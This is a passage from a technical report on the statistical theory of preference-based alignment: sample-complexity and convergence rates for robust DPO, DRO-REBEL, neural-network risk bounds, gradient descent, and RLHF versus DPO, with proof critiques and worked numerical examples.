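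The robust method has a different target from ordinary DPO. Suppose annotators compare only two responses and choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time, so the true log-odds are 1. A KL radius of 0.04 allows this share to fall to 60%. This is the worst case for any policy that favors $a$, so robust DPO converges to log-odds of 0.41. With $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, it produces $a$ 69% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary DPO. The robust policy is better if users prefer $a$ only 60% of the time, but worse if they agree with the annotators. The convergence theorems bound the distance to this robust target, not the distance to $\theta^*$.

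Methods called "robust" in this literature can have nearly opposite effects. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for flipped labels increases the fitted log-odds, whereas the distributionally robust method of Xu and colleagues can reduce them. Their practical KL algorithm weights each labeled pair in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. Flipped labels tend to have high losses, so they get extra weight. For two responses compared many times, this weighting multiplies the fitted log-odds by $\tau/(1+\tau)$. With $\tau=1$ and 10% flips, the algorithm fits log-odds of 0.76 when the true value is 2.20, half of what plain DPO fits.

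### The slower rate for robust DPO

For the Wasserstein version, Xu and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_W-\theta_W\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},\qquad K=\log(1+e^{4\beta B}).$$

Here $\theta_W$ is the robust target, $\hat\theta_W$ its estimate, and $\gamma=\beta^2s$ as before. In this bound, $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance under every distribution within the radius, not a ridge term. The bound for the KL version has the same dependence on $n$, so the Euclidean error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in both cases.

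With $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$, $d=10$ and 95% confidence, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.4, and the bound on the squared error is then $309{,}000/\sqrt n$. This bound becomes informative at about 600,000 pairs. Guaranteeing an error of 1 takes about 95 billion pairs, compared with about 170 million under the Euclidean bound for ordinary DPO.

The slower rate comes from the proof. The proof for ordinary DPO bounds the gradient at the target directly. In the robust problem, the worst distribution changes with $\theta$, so Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the loss, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the parameter error can be of order $n^{-1/4}$. They leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate.

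Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) bound the robust loss itself in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They measure shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their algorithm needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, with about $1/\epsilon^2$ pairs in each minibatch, to bring the robust loss of a linear reward model within order $\epsilon$ of its minimum. They report similar requirements for robust DPO. These requirements concern the loss, so they are consistent with a parameter error of order $n^{-1/4}$.

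### Is the bound really free of the dimension?

The bound of Xu and colleagues does not depend on the number of features, $d$. This would be surprising if it were correct, since even ordinary DPO has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the proof does not support it. The lemma on the loss fixes a parameter vector before the data are drawn and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average loss there. The proof then uses the lemma at $\hat\theta_W$, which depends on the data. An estimate chosen to make the observed loss small tends to have a higher loss on new data, and this difference grows with $d$. The proof therefore needs the average loss to be close to its expectation for all parameter vectors in the ball at once, which the lemma does not show.

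Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, identify this gap and note that the same problem affects an auxiliary variable that the proof uses to rewrite the worst case. In their own related setting, they close the gap by covering the parameter set with a fine grid. This adds a factor of about $\sqrt{d\log n}$ to the bound on the squared error but leaves the $n^{-1/4}$ rate unchanged up to logarithms.

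Dimension also enters through $\lambda$. With features of norm at most 1, $\lambda$ cannot exceed $4/d$, so the factor $1/\lambda$ is at least $d/4$.

The assumption behind $\lambda$ is stronger than it looks, because the data must be informative under every distribution within the radius. Suppose we use the pool in which 98% of the pairs compare $a$ with $b$ and 2% involve $c$. Removing every pair with $c$ changes the distribution by a KL divergence of $-\log 0.98\approx0.02$, so for any radius above that, $\lambda=0$ and the KL theorem does not apply. If all three pairs are equally common, $\lambda$ does not reach zero until the radius is about 1.10.

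### Regression on reward differences

Sahu and Wells do obtain a faster rate, but for a method that uses different data. Their method, DRO-REBEL, is a robust version of REBEL, which trains a policy by regression. In each round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to each prompt, and a reward model or another scoring rule supplies the difference of their rewards, $\Delta r$. The loss for a pair is

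$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\Delta r\right)^2,$$

where $1/\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case average of this loss over nearby distributions.

For log-linear policies, the squared loss has the same curvature at every reward difference, so the factor $1/s$, which grows exponentially with the reward range in DPO's bound, disappears. The KL version still has an exponential constant, which comes from reweighting the worst-case pairs. Replacing the logistic loss does not by itself change the rate, however. Using essentially the same argument as Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells first prove that the squared error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared distances, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round.

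They then improve the squared error to order $d/n$, up to logarithms, for the Wasserstein and KL versions. The error itself then shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, as in ordinary DPO. The new proofs track how random errors shrink close to the target instead of bounding the loss over the whole parameter set. They need further conditions:

- Every distribution within the radius must inform every feature direction, in every round. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest covariance eigenvalue this guarantees.
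- For the Wasserstein version, the worst-case distributions must vary regularly enough for the proof to write the gradient as an average over the data.
- For the KL version, the observed reward differences must contain a minimum amount of noise.

The order $d/n$ describes only the explicit factors of $d$ and $n$ in the bounds. The Wasserstein bound also contains $1/\kappa^2$, and $\kappa$ is at most $4/d$, so the guaranteed squared error is no better than order $d^3/n$. The KL bound contains $1/\kappa$, which gives order $d^2/n$ at best.

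A reward difference also carries more information than a preference label, because it measures how much better one response is. The theorem assumes that this difference equals the true difference plus noise with mean zero. A systematic error in the reward model would break that assumption and shift the target, just as flipped labels do. The faster rate therefore does not give the number of human comparisons that robust DPO needs.

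Sahu and Wells state in their introduction that the same techniques give order $d/n$ for the two robust DPO methods of Xu and colleagues. In their later discussion, they say only that the analysis "should also go through" if certain conditions can be verified for the DPO loss. They also leave the faster rate for the chi-squared version as a conjecture. In their experiment with shifting preferences between angry and fearful text, that version was the most stable of the methods they tested.

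## Neural networks and imperfect training

The parameter bound for DPO assumes a log-linear policy and training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Both assumptions usually fail when developers fine-tune a whole neural network. A tiny network can illustrate what changes. Its predicted log-odds for a pair equal $uv$, the product of two weights in consecutive layers, and a label in favor of the first response has loss $\log(1+e^{-uv})$.

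The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give a loss of 0.313, but the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, gives 0.693. The loss is therefore not convex, since a convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at $(0,0)$ is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though some nearby weights give a lower loss.

The labels do not determine the weights either, because $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,0.5)$ all give the same prediction. In a larger network, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the policy. The distance from $\hat\theta$ to one particular $\theta^*$ means little, so theorems for neural networks bound the error of the predictions or of the policy instead.

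### A risk bound for neural networks

Wills and colleagues bound the excess logistic risk when the implicit reward is a neural network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network takes the prompt and response as input, encoded as $q$ numbers in a bounded range. Its output is clipped to between $-b$ and $b$, where $b$ is at least as large as any true score. Predicted log-odds then lie between $-2b$ and $2b$, so the loss on a pair cannot exceed $M=\log(1+e^{2b})$. Without clipping, the loss on one confident mistake could be arbitrarily large, and the average over $n$ pairs might be a poor estimate of the expected loss.

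Their Theorem 12 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the network with the lowest training loss has an excess risk of at most

$$C\,(DW)^{-4a/q}\;+\;\frac{\mathcal I}{24}\;+\;8\,\mathfrak R_n\;+\;2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is zero under the Bradley-Terry model. The other three terms need more explanation.

**Approximation.** The first term bounds the error of the best network of a given size, where $D$ sets the depth and $W$ sets the width. The exponent $a$, which is at most 1, describes how smooth the true score is: moving the input by a distance $h$ changes the score by at most a constant times $h^a$. With $a=1$ and a ten-dimensional input, halving this term requires a 5.7-fold increase in $DW$. With a 4,096-dimensional input, it requires a $2^{1024}$-fold increase, so smoothness alone cannot explain why networks of practical size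 work on language.

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the network can fit noise. To compute it, one assigns a random sign to each of $n$ inputs, finds the network whose scores agree best with the signs, and averages that agreement over many draws. If the network can fit any signs, $\mathfrak R_n=b$. At $b=2$ the term is then 16, but the loss cannot exceed 4.0, so the bound is uninformative for networks large enough to memorize their dataset. The factor of 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which arise because each prediction subtracts two scores, the proof compares the data with a second random sample, and the training loss can differ from the expected loss at both the learned network and the best one.

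The last term, the confidence term, accounts for unlucky datasets. With $b=2$, 95% confidence and 10,000 pairs, it is 0.109. This alone is nearly as large as the excess risk of a predictor that ignores the data and always predicts 50%, which is 0.111 if every true preference is 73%.

### Why the theorem gives no explicit rate

A larger network lowers the approximation term but can raise $\mathfrak R_n$. Wills and colleagues leave the choice of network size as a function of $n$ to future work, so their theorem does not establish how fast the total shrinks.

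Standard complexity bounds for ReLU networks can fill this gap roughly. They make $\mathfrak R_n$ of order $DW/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. Balancing this against the approximation term gives an excess risk of order

$$n^{-2a/(q+4a)}.$$

With $a=1$ and ten inputs, the rate is $n^{-1/7}$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many pairs. More careful proofs can improve the rate to about $n^{-1/6}$. No method does better in the worst case if the score is known only to be smooth.

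### From risk to accuracy

The earlier bound on the shortfall in preference accuracy, $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess risk, applies here too. Let $p$ be the true probability that the first response wins and $\hat p$ the predicted one. Choosing the wrong winner lowers accuracy by at most $2|p-\hat p|$. The excess risk on the pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, which is at least $2(p-\hat p)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. Combining these two inequalities gives the square-root bound.

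The square root halves the exponent of any rate, so a risk of order $n^{-1/2}$ guarantees an accuracy shortfall of at most order $n^{-1/4}$. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the confidence term alone allows a shortfall of 47 percentage points, while random guessing would fall short by only 23. Reducing that term's contribution to 5 points would take about 76 million pairs.

The root is necessary only when there are near-ties. If the more popular response wins at least 60% of the time in every pair, then by the same argument the shortfall is at most ten times the excess risk. Getting the confidence term down to the same 5 points then takes about 4.8 million pairs.

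### Guarantees for general policy classes

Accurate predictions on the sampled pairs do not guarantee a good policy. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound the error of the policy itself, for any policy class and for many losses, including those of DPO and IPO. Their result has four main ingredients:

- **A benchmark policy $\pi^*$.** This policy must lie in the class and achieve the lowest expected loss on every single pair. With DPO's loss and Bradley-Terry labels, it is the optimum of the regularized objective.
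- **Bounded log-ratios.** For any policy in the class, the log-ratios of two responses differ by at most $H$.
- **Curvature.** The constant $c$ describes how quickly the expected loss rises as the log-ratio differences move away from the benchmark's. For DPO it can be as small as $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta H)$.
- **Coverage.** Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the error in the log-probability of a response, minus its average under the sampling policy for that prompt. The mean of $\Delta^2$ under $\pi^*$ must be at most $C$ times its mean under the sampling policy.

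If the learned policy's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^H}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

They take $\epsilon$ to be typically of order $n^{-1/2}$, which gives a KL divergence of order $n^{-1/4}$.

That rate is slower than necessary, because the two square-root terms can be removed. For each prompt, the divergence equals

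$$\log\mathbb E_{\pi^*}e^{\Delta}-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Delta.$$

The proof bounds the two parts separately and shows that the first is at most $\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Delta+\frac{e^H}{2}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Delta^2$. Subtracting the second part before bounding anything else cancels $\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Delta$ and leaves only the last term of the theorem. The divergence is then of the same order as $\epsilon$. For a finite class and Bradley-Terry labels, $\epsilon$ can be of order $1/n$, which recovers the $1/n$ rate of *Alignment as Distribution Learning*.

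The theorem favors losses with high curvature, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend IPO's squared loss. However, squared loss often has no benchmark policy when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its best prediction for a pair is $2p-1$. In the three-response example with rewards 1, 0 and $-1$, the best predictions are 0.46 for $a$ against $b$, 0.46 for $b$ against $c$, and 0.76 for $a$ against $c$. A single policy could produce all three only if the first two summed to the third, but they sum to 0.92. An appendix relaxes the requirement that a benchmark policy exist to approximate realizability.

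They also measured log-ratios and curvature while training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows the runs that used the reference policy. The reported curvatures omit the factor $\beta^2$ that the theorem requires, so the last column includes it.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Average log-ratio difference at the end | Reported curvature | Curvature with $\beta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
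| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With these values, the factor $e^H/(2c)$ is about $5\times10^{36}$ for DPO and 110 for IPO. The DPO value is far too large to be useful for prediction, but the ordering matches the experiment, in which DPO's summaries eventually became much worse than IPO's.

### How fast gradient descent approaches the minimum

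Theorem 5.3 of Nika and colleagues gives the $(1-\beta/n)^t$ rate mentioned earlier for log-linear policies, but their proof does not establish it. The constants printed in the appendix give a factor of the form $1-k/(\beta n)$, so a smaller $\beta$ speeds up training instead of slowing it down.

More seriously, the proof bounds the squared length of the gradient, which is a sum of $n$ vectors, from below by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. This drops the cross terms, which can be negative. The lower bound is always positive, but the gradient is zero at any minimizer inside the ball.

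A textbook argument still gives exponential convergence. If the data inform every direction, the curvature of the loss lies between $\beta^2s\lambda_{\min}$ and $\beta^2\lambda_{\max}/4$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the extreme eigenvalues of the data covariance and $s$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid. With step size $4/(\beta^2\lambda_{\max})$, projected gradient descent satisfies

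$$\|\theta_t-\hat\theta\|_2^2\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{4s\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\Big)^t\|\theta_0-\hat\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The number of pairs does not appear in this rate, and $\beta$ matters only through $s$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $B=10$ as before, if all eigenvalues are equal, the squared distance falls by a factor of $e$ in about 14 steps for any $n$. The stated rate would require 100,000 steps at $n=10{,}000$.

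The choice of pairs can slow training considerably. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, the remaining error eventually shrinks by about 54% per step if all pairs are equally common. If 98% of the pairs compare $a$ with $b$, the error shrinks by only about 0.9% per step in the direction that separates $c$ from the others.

*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO* (2025) proves an exponential rate for a parameterization closer to that of real language models. Unembeddings are the vectors that a model multiplies with its internal representation of a query to score possible outputs. The rate depends on three quantities:

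- the condition number of the matrix of query embeddings, which is large if the queries barely vary in some direction
- the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, which has responses as nodes and compared pairs as edges
- the maximum degree of that graph, which is the largest number of comparisons that involve the same response

The last two correspond to $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. Suppose there are ten responses to one query and annotators' choices are nearly even. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the ratio $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is 1. If they compare one response with each of the other nine, the ratio is 10, and if they compare each response only with the next one in a chain, it is 40. The required number of steps grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. If the graph has two disconnected parts, the connectivity is zero, and training cannot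 determine the reward differences between them.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO's solutions and convergence depend on the support and quality of the distribution that generates the responses.

### When further training stops helping

If training stops at a loss $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ above the lowest possible training loss, the risk bound of Wills and colleagues grows by exactly $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$. In the accuracy bound, this term appears inside the square root.

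For log-linear policies, the training error can fall below the sampling error after few steps. Nika and colleagues bound the regularized gap by a sampling term of order $d/(\beta n)$ plus a training term of order $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$. With $\beta=0.1$, $d=10$ and 10,000 pairs, the two terms are equal after about 690,000 steps, ignoring constants. With the textbook rate and equal eigenvalues instead, they are equal after about 95 steps, and this number grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

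Further training can also make a neural network worse. In the T5 experiment, a Gemini model rated DPO's summaries as improving until about 2,000 steps and then becoming much worse. The squared-loss runs peaked after a similar number of steps but remained far more stable. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell sharply, while the gap between them kept growing.

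Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO's low curvature and growing log-ratios. This growth is the same problem that arises with separable data, since a large enough network can usually fit every label. The final average of 73.2 corresponds to predicting the recorded winner with 99.93% probability, which is far more certain than most judgments about summaries. The squared loss, by contrast, has a finite target, which is a log-ratio difference of 2 at $\beta=0.5$.

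Early stopping limits this growth. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a constraint on the policy class, since gradient descent cannot move far from its starting point in a few steps. The best stopping time therefore balances the error from stopping before the network learns useful patterns against the error from training until it fits noise in the labels.

### Reading measured learning curves

To test a sample-complexity result, a learning curve must plot error against the number of preference pairs $n$, with a separate policy trained at each dataset size. The curves in the T5 experiment track training steps on a fixed dataset, so they show when to stop training but not how fast the error falls with $n$.

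Even a curve over dataset sizes can mislead if the larger datasets contain different kinds of pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the preferred responses plays a dominant role in DPO's performance. If a developer doubles a dataset by adding responses from a stronger model, the curve may improve because of the quality of those responses rather than the number of pairs. Using random subsets of one pool as the smaller datasets avoids this problem.

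If every run lasts one epoch, the policies trained on little data are also undertrained, which makes the curve look too steep. With a batch size of 32, one epoch takes about 31 steps on 1,000 pairs and 2,000 steps on 64,000. Using held-out pairs to choose the stopping time for each dataset size is better.

### Testing a rate by simulation

In a simulation, the true parameters are known, so one can measure the error directly:

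1. Fix $\theta^*$, the reference policy and the sampling policy.
2. Choose dataset sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600.
3. At each size, draw several hundred independent datasets and generate labels from the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Train until the gradient is close to zero, and compute the root-mean-square error over the datasets.
5. Plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of $n$ and measure the slope.

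If the error is proportional to $n^{-r}$, a log-log plot of error against $n$ has slope $-r$. A log-linear policy should show a slope of $-1/2$ for the parameter error and $-1$ for the excess risk and the regularized gap. For a neural network, the true rewards can come from a second, fixed network, and the error should be measured on predictions or policies because the weights are not identified.

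The table shows what to expect in the three-response example with equally common pairs and $\beta=0.5$. The numbers come from large-sample formulas, which are least accurate at 100 pairs. The third column adds a training error of fixed length 0.1 in a random direction.

| Pairs | Exact training | Training error of 0.1 | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
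| 1,600 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 6,400 | 0.088 | 0.133 | 0.75 |
| 25,600 | 0.044 | 0.109 | 0.75 |
| Slope of a line through all five sizes | $-0.50$ | $-0.34$ | $-0.05$ |
| Slope between the last two sizes | $-0.50$ | $-0.14$ | $0.00$ |

The error in the third column is leveling off at 0.1, although a line fitted to it could look like a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. The leveling off shows in the slopes between neighboring values of $n$, which keep moving toward zero instead of settling at a constant.

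Several other things can distort the slope:

- **Small datasets.** Separated data send the unconstrained estimate to infinity, while a bound on the parameters caps the error. The first makes the curve too steep at the start and the second too flat.
- **Too few repetitions.** With one dataset at each of the five sizes, the slope has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to separate $-1/2$ from $-1/4$ reliably. With 200 datasets per size, it is about 0.01.
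- **Errors that cancel.** The unregularized gap against $\pi^*$ can be positive or negative. Its typical size falls as $n^{-1/2}$, but its average over many datasets falls as $1/n$ because the leading errors cancel. One should average its absolute value.
- **Settings that change with $n$.** If the network grows or $\beta$ shrinks as the dataset grows, the slope describes the whole procedure and not DPO at fixed settings.

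Excess risk is much harder to measure with real labels than in a simulation, because the lowest possible risk is unknown and the test loss is noisy. Fitting ten parameters to 1,000 pairs gives an excess risk of about 0.005. If one response in each pair is preferred with probability 73%, the average loss on 10,000 test pairs has a standard error of 0.004, almost as large as the excess risk itself. A simulation avoids this noise because one can compute the expected loss from the true probabilities.

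## Comparison with RLHF when both models are correct

With the same linear features, DPO and RLHF return the same policy from the same labels, so neither needs fewer pairs than the other. Suppose RLHF fits a reward $\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$ by minimizing

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+\exp(-\omega^\top z_i)\big)$$

over a set $\mathcal W$ of allowed parameters. The DPO loss is the same function with $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$ in place of $\omega$. If DPO searches the matching set, which contains $\theta_0+\omega/\beta$ for every $\omega$ in $\mathcal W$, the two minimizers satisfy

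$$\hat\theta=\theta_0+\frac{\hat\omega}{\beta}.$$

In its second stage, RLHF maximizes the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. By the closed form for the best policy, the solution is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat\omega^\top\phi(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;e^{(\theta_0+\hat\omega/\beta)^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

which is DPO's policy $\pi_{\hat\theta}$. If several parameters minimize the loss, the two sets of minimizers still correspond one to one, and the policies agree if both methods break the tie in the same way.

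In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, DPO's estimate $(1.7,0.3,-2)$ corresponds to estimated rewards of $0.85$, $0.15$ and $-1$. Both methods then produce $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities 0.787, 0.194 and 0.019, so every error in the first table of this report applies to both.

The limits on the parameters have to match as well. A ball of radius $F$ around zero for the reward parameter corresponds to a ball of radius $F/\beta$ around $\theta_0$ for DPO. Many theorems center DPO's ball at zero instead, and the two estimates can then differ if one lies on the boundary. The proof does not use the Bradley-Terry model, so mislabeled pairs affect both methods equally.

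Shi and colleagues also state that the two methods have the same sample complexity in this setting. Because they define the policy class as the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, the equivalence holds even if the reference policy is not log-linear.

### Two bounds that seem to disagree

Nika and colleagues nevertheless report different rates, of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy features. They conclude that when $d_R = d_P$, RLHF seems to do better on small datasets and DPO on large ones.

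Their theorems concern the unregularized gap $G$ against the policy that maximizes reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward parameter has norm at most $F$, and the policy parameter has norm at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gaps are

$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})-D(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=\Theta\Big(\frac{\Lambda_R}{S_R}\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{n}+\lambda S_R^2F^2}\Big),$$

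$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})-D(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=\Theta\Big(\Lambda_P\Big[\frac{d_P+1}{\beta n}+\beta\lambda B^2\Big]\Big).$$

$\Theta$ means that the expression is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constant factors. $D$ is a regularization term, $\lambda$ is a ridge term, and $S_R$ is the slope of the sigmoid at log-odds of $2F$. The constant in the DPO theorem includes the counterpart of $S_R$.

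The coverage factor $\Lambda_R$ equals $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance for the reward features. Nika and colleagues define $\Lambda_P$ in the same way for the policy features, but their proof uses its square, $1/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda)$.

The RLHF theorem has no minimum sample size. The DPO theorem requires $n$ to be at least of order $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_P^\dagger)/(\beta B^2)$, where $\hat\Sigma_P^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the data covariance for the policy features. The supporting lemma has $\beta^2$ in place of $\beta$, and the proof uses the condition only for the lower bound. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=10$ and ten nonzero covariance eigenvalues of 0.4, the lemma requires about 25 pairs, ignoring constants.

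In the same lemma, the squared parameter error is misprinted as order $d/(\beta n)$. It should be $d/(\beta^2n)$, as derived earlier. The theorem's final order is correct because it follows from the earlier rate.

### What the regularization term hides

Nika and colleagues define $D$ as the unregularized gap minus the regularized gap, so the left-hand sides are regularized gaps and both main terms bound them. When the features and parameter limits match, the two policies are identical, so both upper bounds apply to both methods and the smaller one is the better guarantee. The switch from RLHF to DPO as $n$ grows therefore comes from the difference between the two proofs.

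The lower bound for RLHF seems to rule this out, since it makes the main term at least of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. But its proof uses a result of Zhu and colleagues about the unregularized gap, and that result applies to every method that learns from the pairs, including DPO.

The proof also sets the reference policy equal to the reward maximizer. RLHF with a KL penalty can only produce responses that the reference policy produces, and here those responses all have the highest reward, so RLHF's gap is zero whatever the labels are. The argument therefore does not establish a slow rate for RLHF's regularized gap.

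The term $D$ also contains a sampling error of its own. Writing out the definition gives

$$D(\hat\pi)=\big[\max_\pi\mathbb E_\pi r^*-J(\pi^*)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The bracket is constant for a fixed $\beta$, but the last term changes roughly linearly with the parameter error. In the three-response example, $D$ is 0.220 at the estimate $(1.7,0.3,-2)$, 0.184 halfway from there to $\theta^*$, and 0.149 at $\theta^*$. Halving the parameter error therefore reduces the distance between $D$ and its limit by about half, from 0.071 to 0.035, while the regularized gap falls from 0.0125 to 0.0027.

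Nika and colleagues bound $D$ for DPO by a constant plus a remainder of order $n^{-3/2}$, but their proof also produces a remainder of order $n^{-1/2}$ that the lemma omits. For both methods, expected reward generally approaches its limit at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, even when the regularized gap shrinks as $1/n$.

Shi and colleagues use the regularized gap for their own comparison. They argue that it is the goal the two methods share and that it avoids the bias the KL penalty adds to the unregularized gap.

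### Why the RLHF proof stops at the square root

Let $\Delta=r^*-\hat r$ be the error of the fitted reward. The RLHF proof of Nika and colleagues starts from the inequality

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Delta-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Delta.$$

This holds because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the estimated reward. The proof then bounds the difference between the two policies by a constant, which gives a bound proportional to the reward error. However, $\hat\pi$ differs from $\pi^*$ only because of that reward error, so their difference is of order $n^{-1/2}/\beta$. Multiplying this by the reward error, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$, gives a bound of order $1/(\beta n)$.

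The right-hand side is in fact exactly

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big],$$

which is about twice the regularized gap when the error is small. For the estimate $(1.7,0.3,-2)$ it is 0.024, while the gap is 0.0125. Bounding the two averages of $\Delta$ separately would give 0.20. When the parameter error halves, that separate bound falls only to 0.11, but the exact difference falls to 0.005.

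Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, identify a similar loss in earlier RLHF proofs. Those proofs apply standard techniques for reward maximization and do not use the curvature that the KL penalty adds to the objective.

Nika and colleagues also add an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ because RLHF optimizes its policy on sampled prompts instead of the full prompt distribution. That error does not arise here because the closed-form policy is optimal for the estimated reward on each prompt separately, so it does not depend on which prompts are sampled.

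### The bounds at 100 and 10,000 pairs

The table uses $d=10$ features for both methods and leaves out constants and coverage factors. Regularization lowers the expected reward by at most $\beta K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reward maximizer to the reference policy. The table sets $K=2$, which is the value if the reference policy produces the best response 14% of the time.

| | 100 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
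|---|---|---|
| RLHF main term, $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| DPO main term at $\beta=0.1$, $d/(\beta n)$ | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Regularization cost at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DPO main term at $\beta=\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Regularization cost at $\beta=\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.63 | 0.063 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the two main terms are equal at $n=d/\beta^2=1{,}000$ pairs. If all eigenvalues of the data covariance are 0.4, the coverage factors are 1.6 for RLHF and, after the correction above, 2.5 for DPO. With these factors included, the terms are equal at 2,500 pairs.

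At 10,000 pairs, almost all of DPO's bound on the unregularized gap comes from the regularization term. Shrinking $\beta$ as $n$ grows balances this term against the other one, as in the earlier calculation. With $\beta=\sqrt{d/n}$, the regularization term is $K\sqrt{d/n}$ and the other is $\sqrt{d/n}$. The total at 10,000 pairs falls from 0.21 to 0.095, but the rate is now $n^{-1/2}$, as in the RLHF bound.

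The parameter limit also has to grow as $\beta$ shrinks, because the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$ increases tenfold between the two sample sizes.

Nika and colleagues point out that RLHF can set $\beta=0$ in its second stage, which removes the regularization term and leaves 0.032 at 10,000 pairs. DPO cannot train with $\beta=0$, because the implicit reward would then be zero for every policy.

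### RLHF at order 1/n

Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove the fast rate for RLHF directly, using labels collected in two batches:

1. Label $m$ pairs generated with the reference policy, fit a reward, and compute its optimal KL-regularized policy.
2. Label $n$ more pairs generated with this intermediate policy, refit the reward to all the labels, and compute the final policy.

The regularized gap is then of order $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-6\delta$ if

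$$m\;\sim\;\frac{Q\,e^{R_{\max}}}{\beta^2}\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta},\qquad n\;\sim\;\frac{e^{R_{\max}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}.$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class. The coverage number $Q$ compares the largest squared disagreement between two reward functions on any single response with their average squared disagreement on responses from the reference policy. A shift common to all responses to a prompt does not count as disagreement.

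The first batch makes the reward error on every response smaller than $\beta$. The intermediate policy then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of the probabilities that matter for the final gap, so the second batch measures the reward accurately on the responses that most affect that gap. Poor coverage therefore increases only the number of samples needed in the first batch, and that number barely grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

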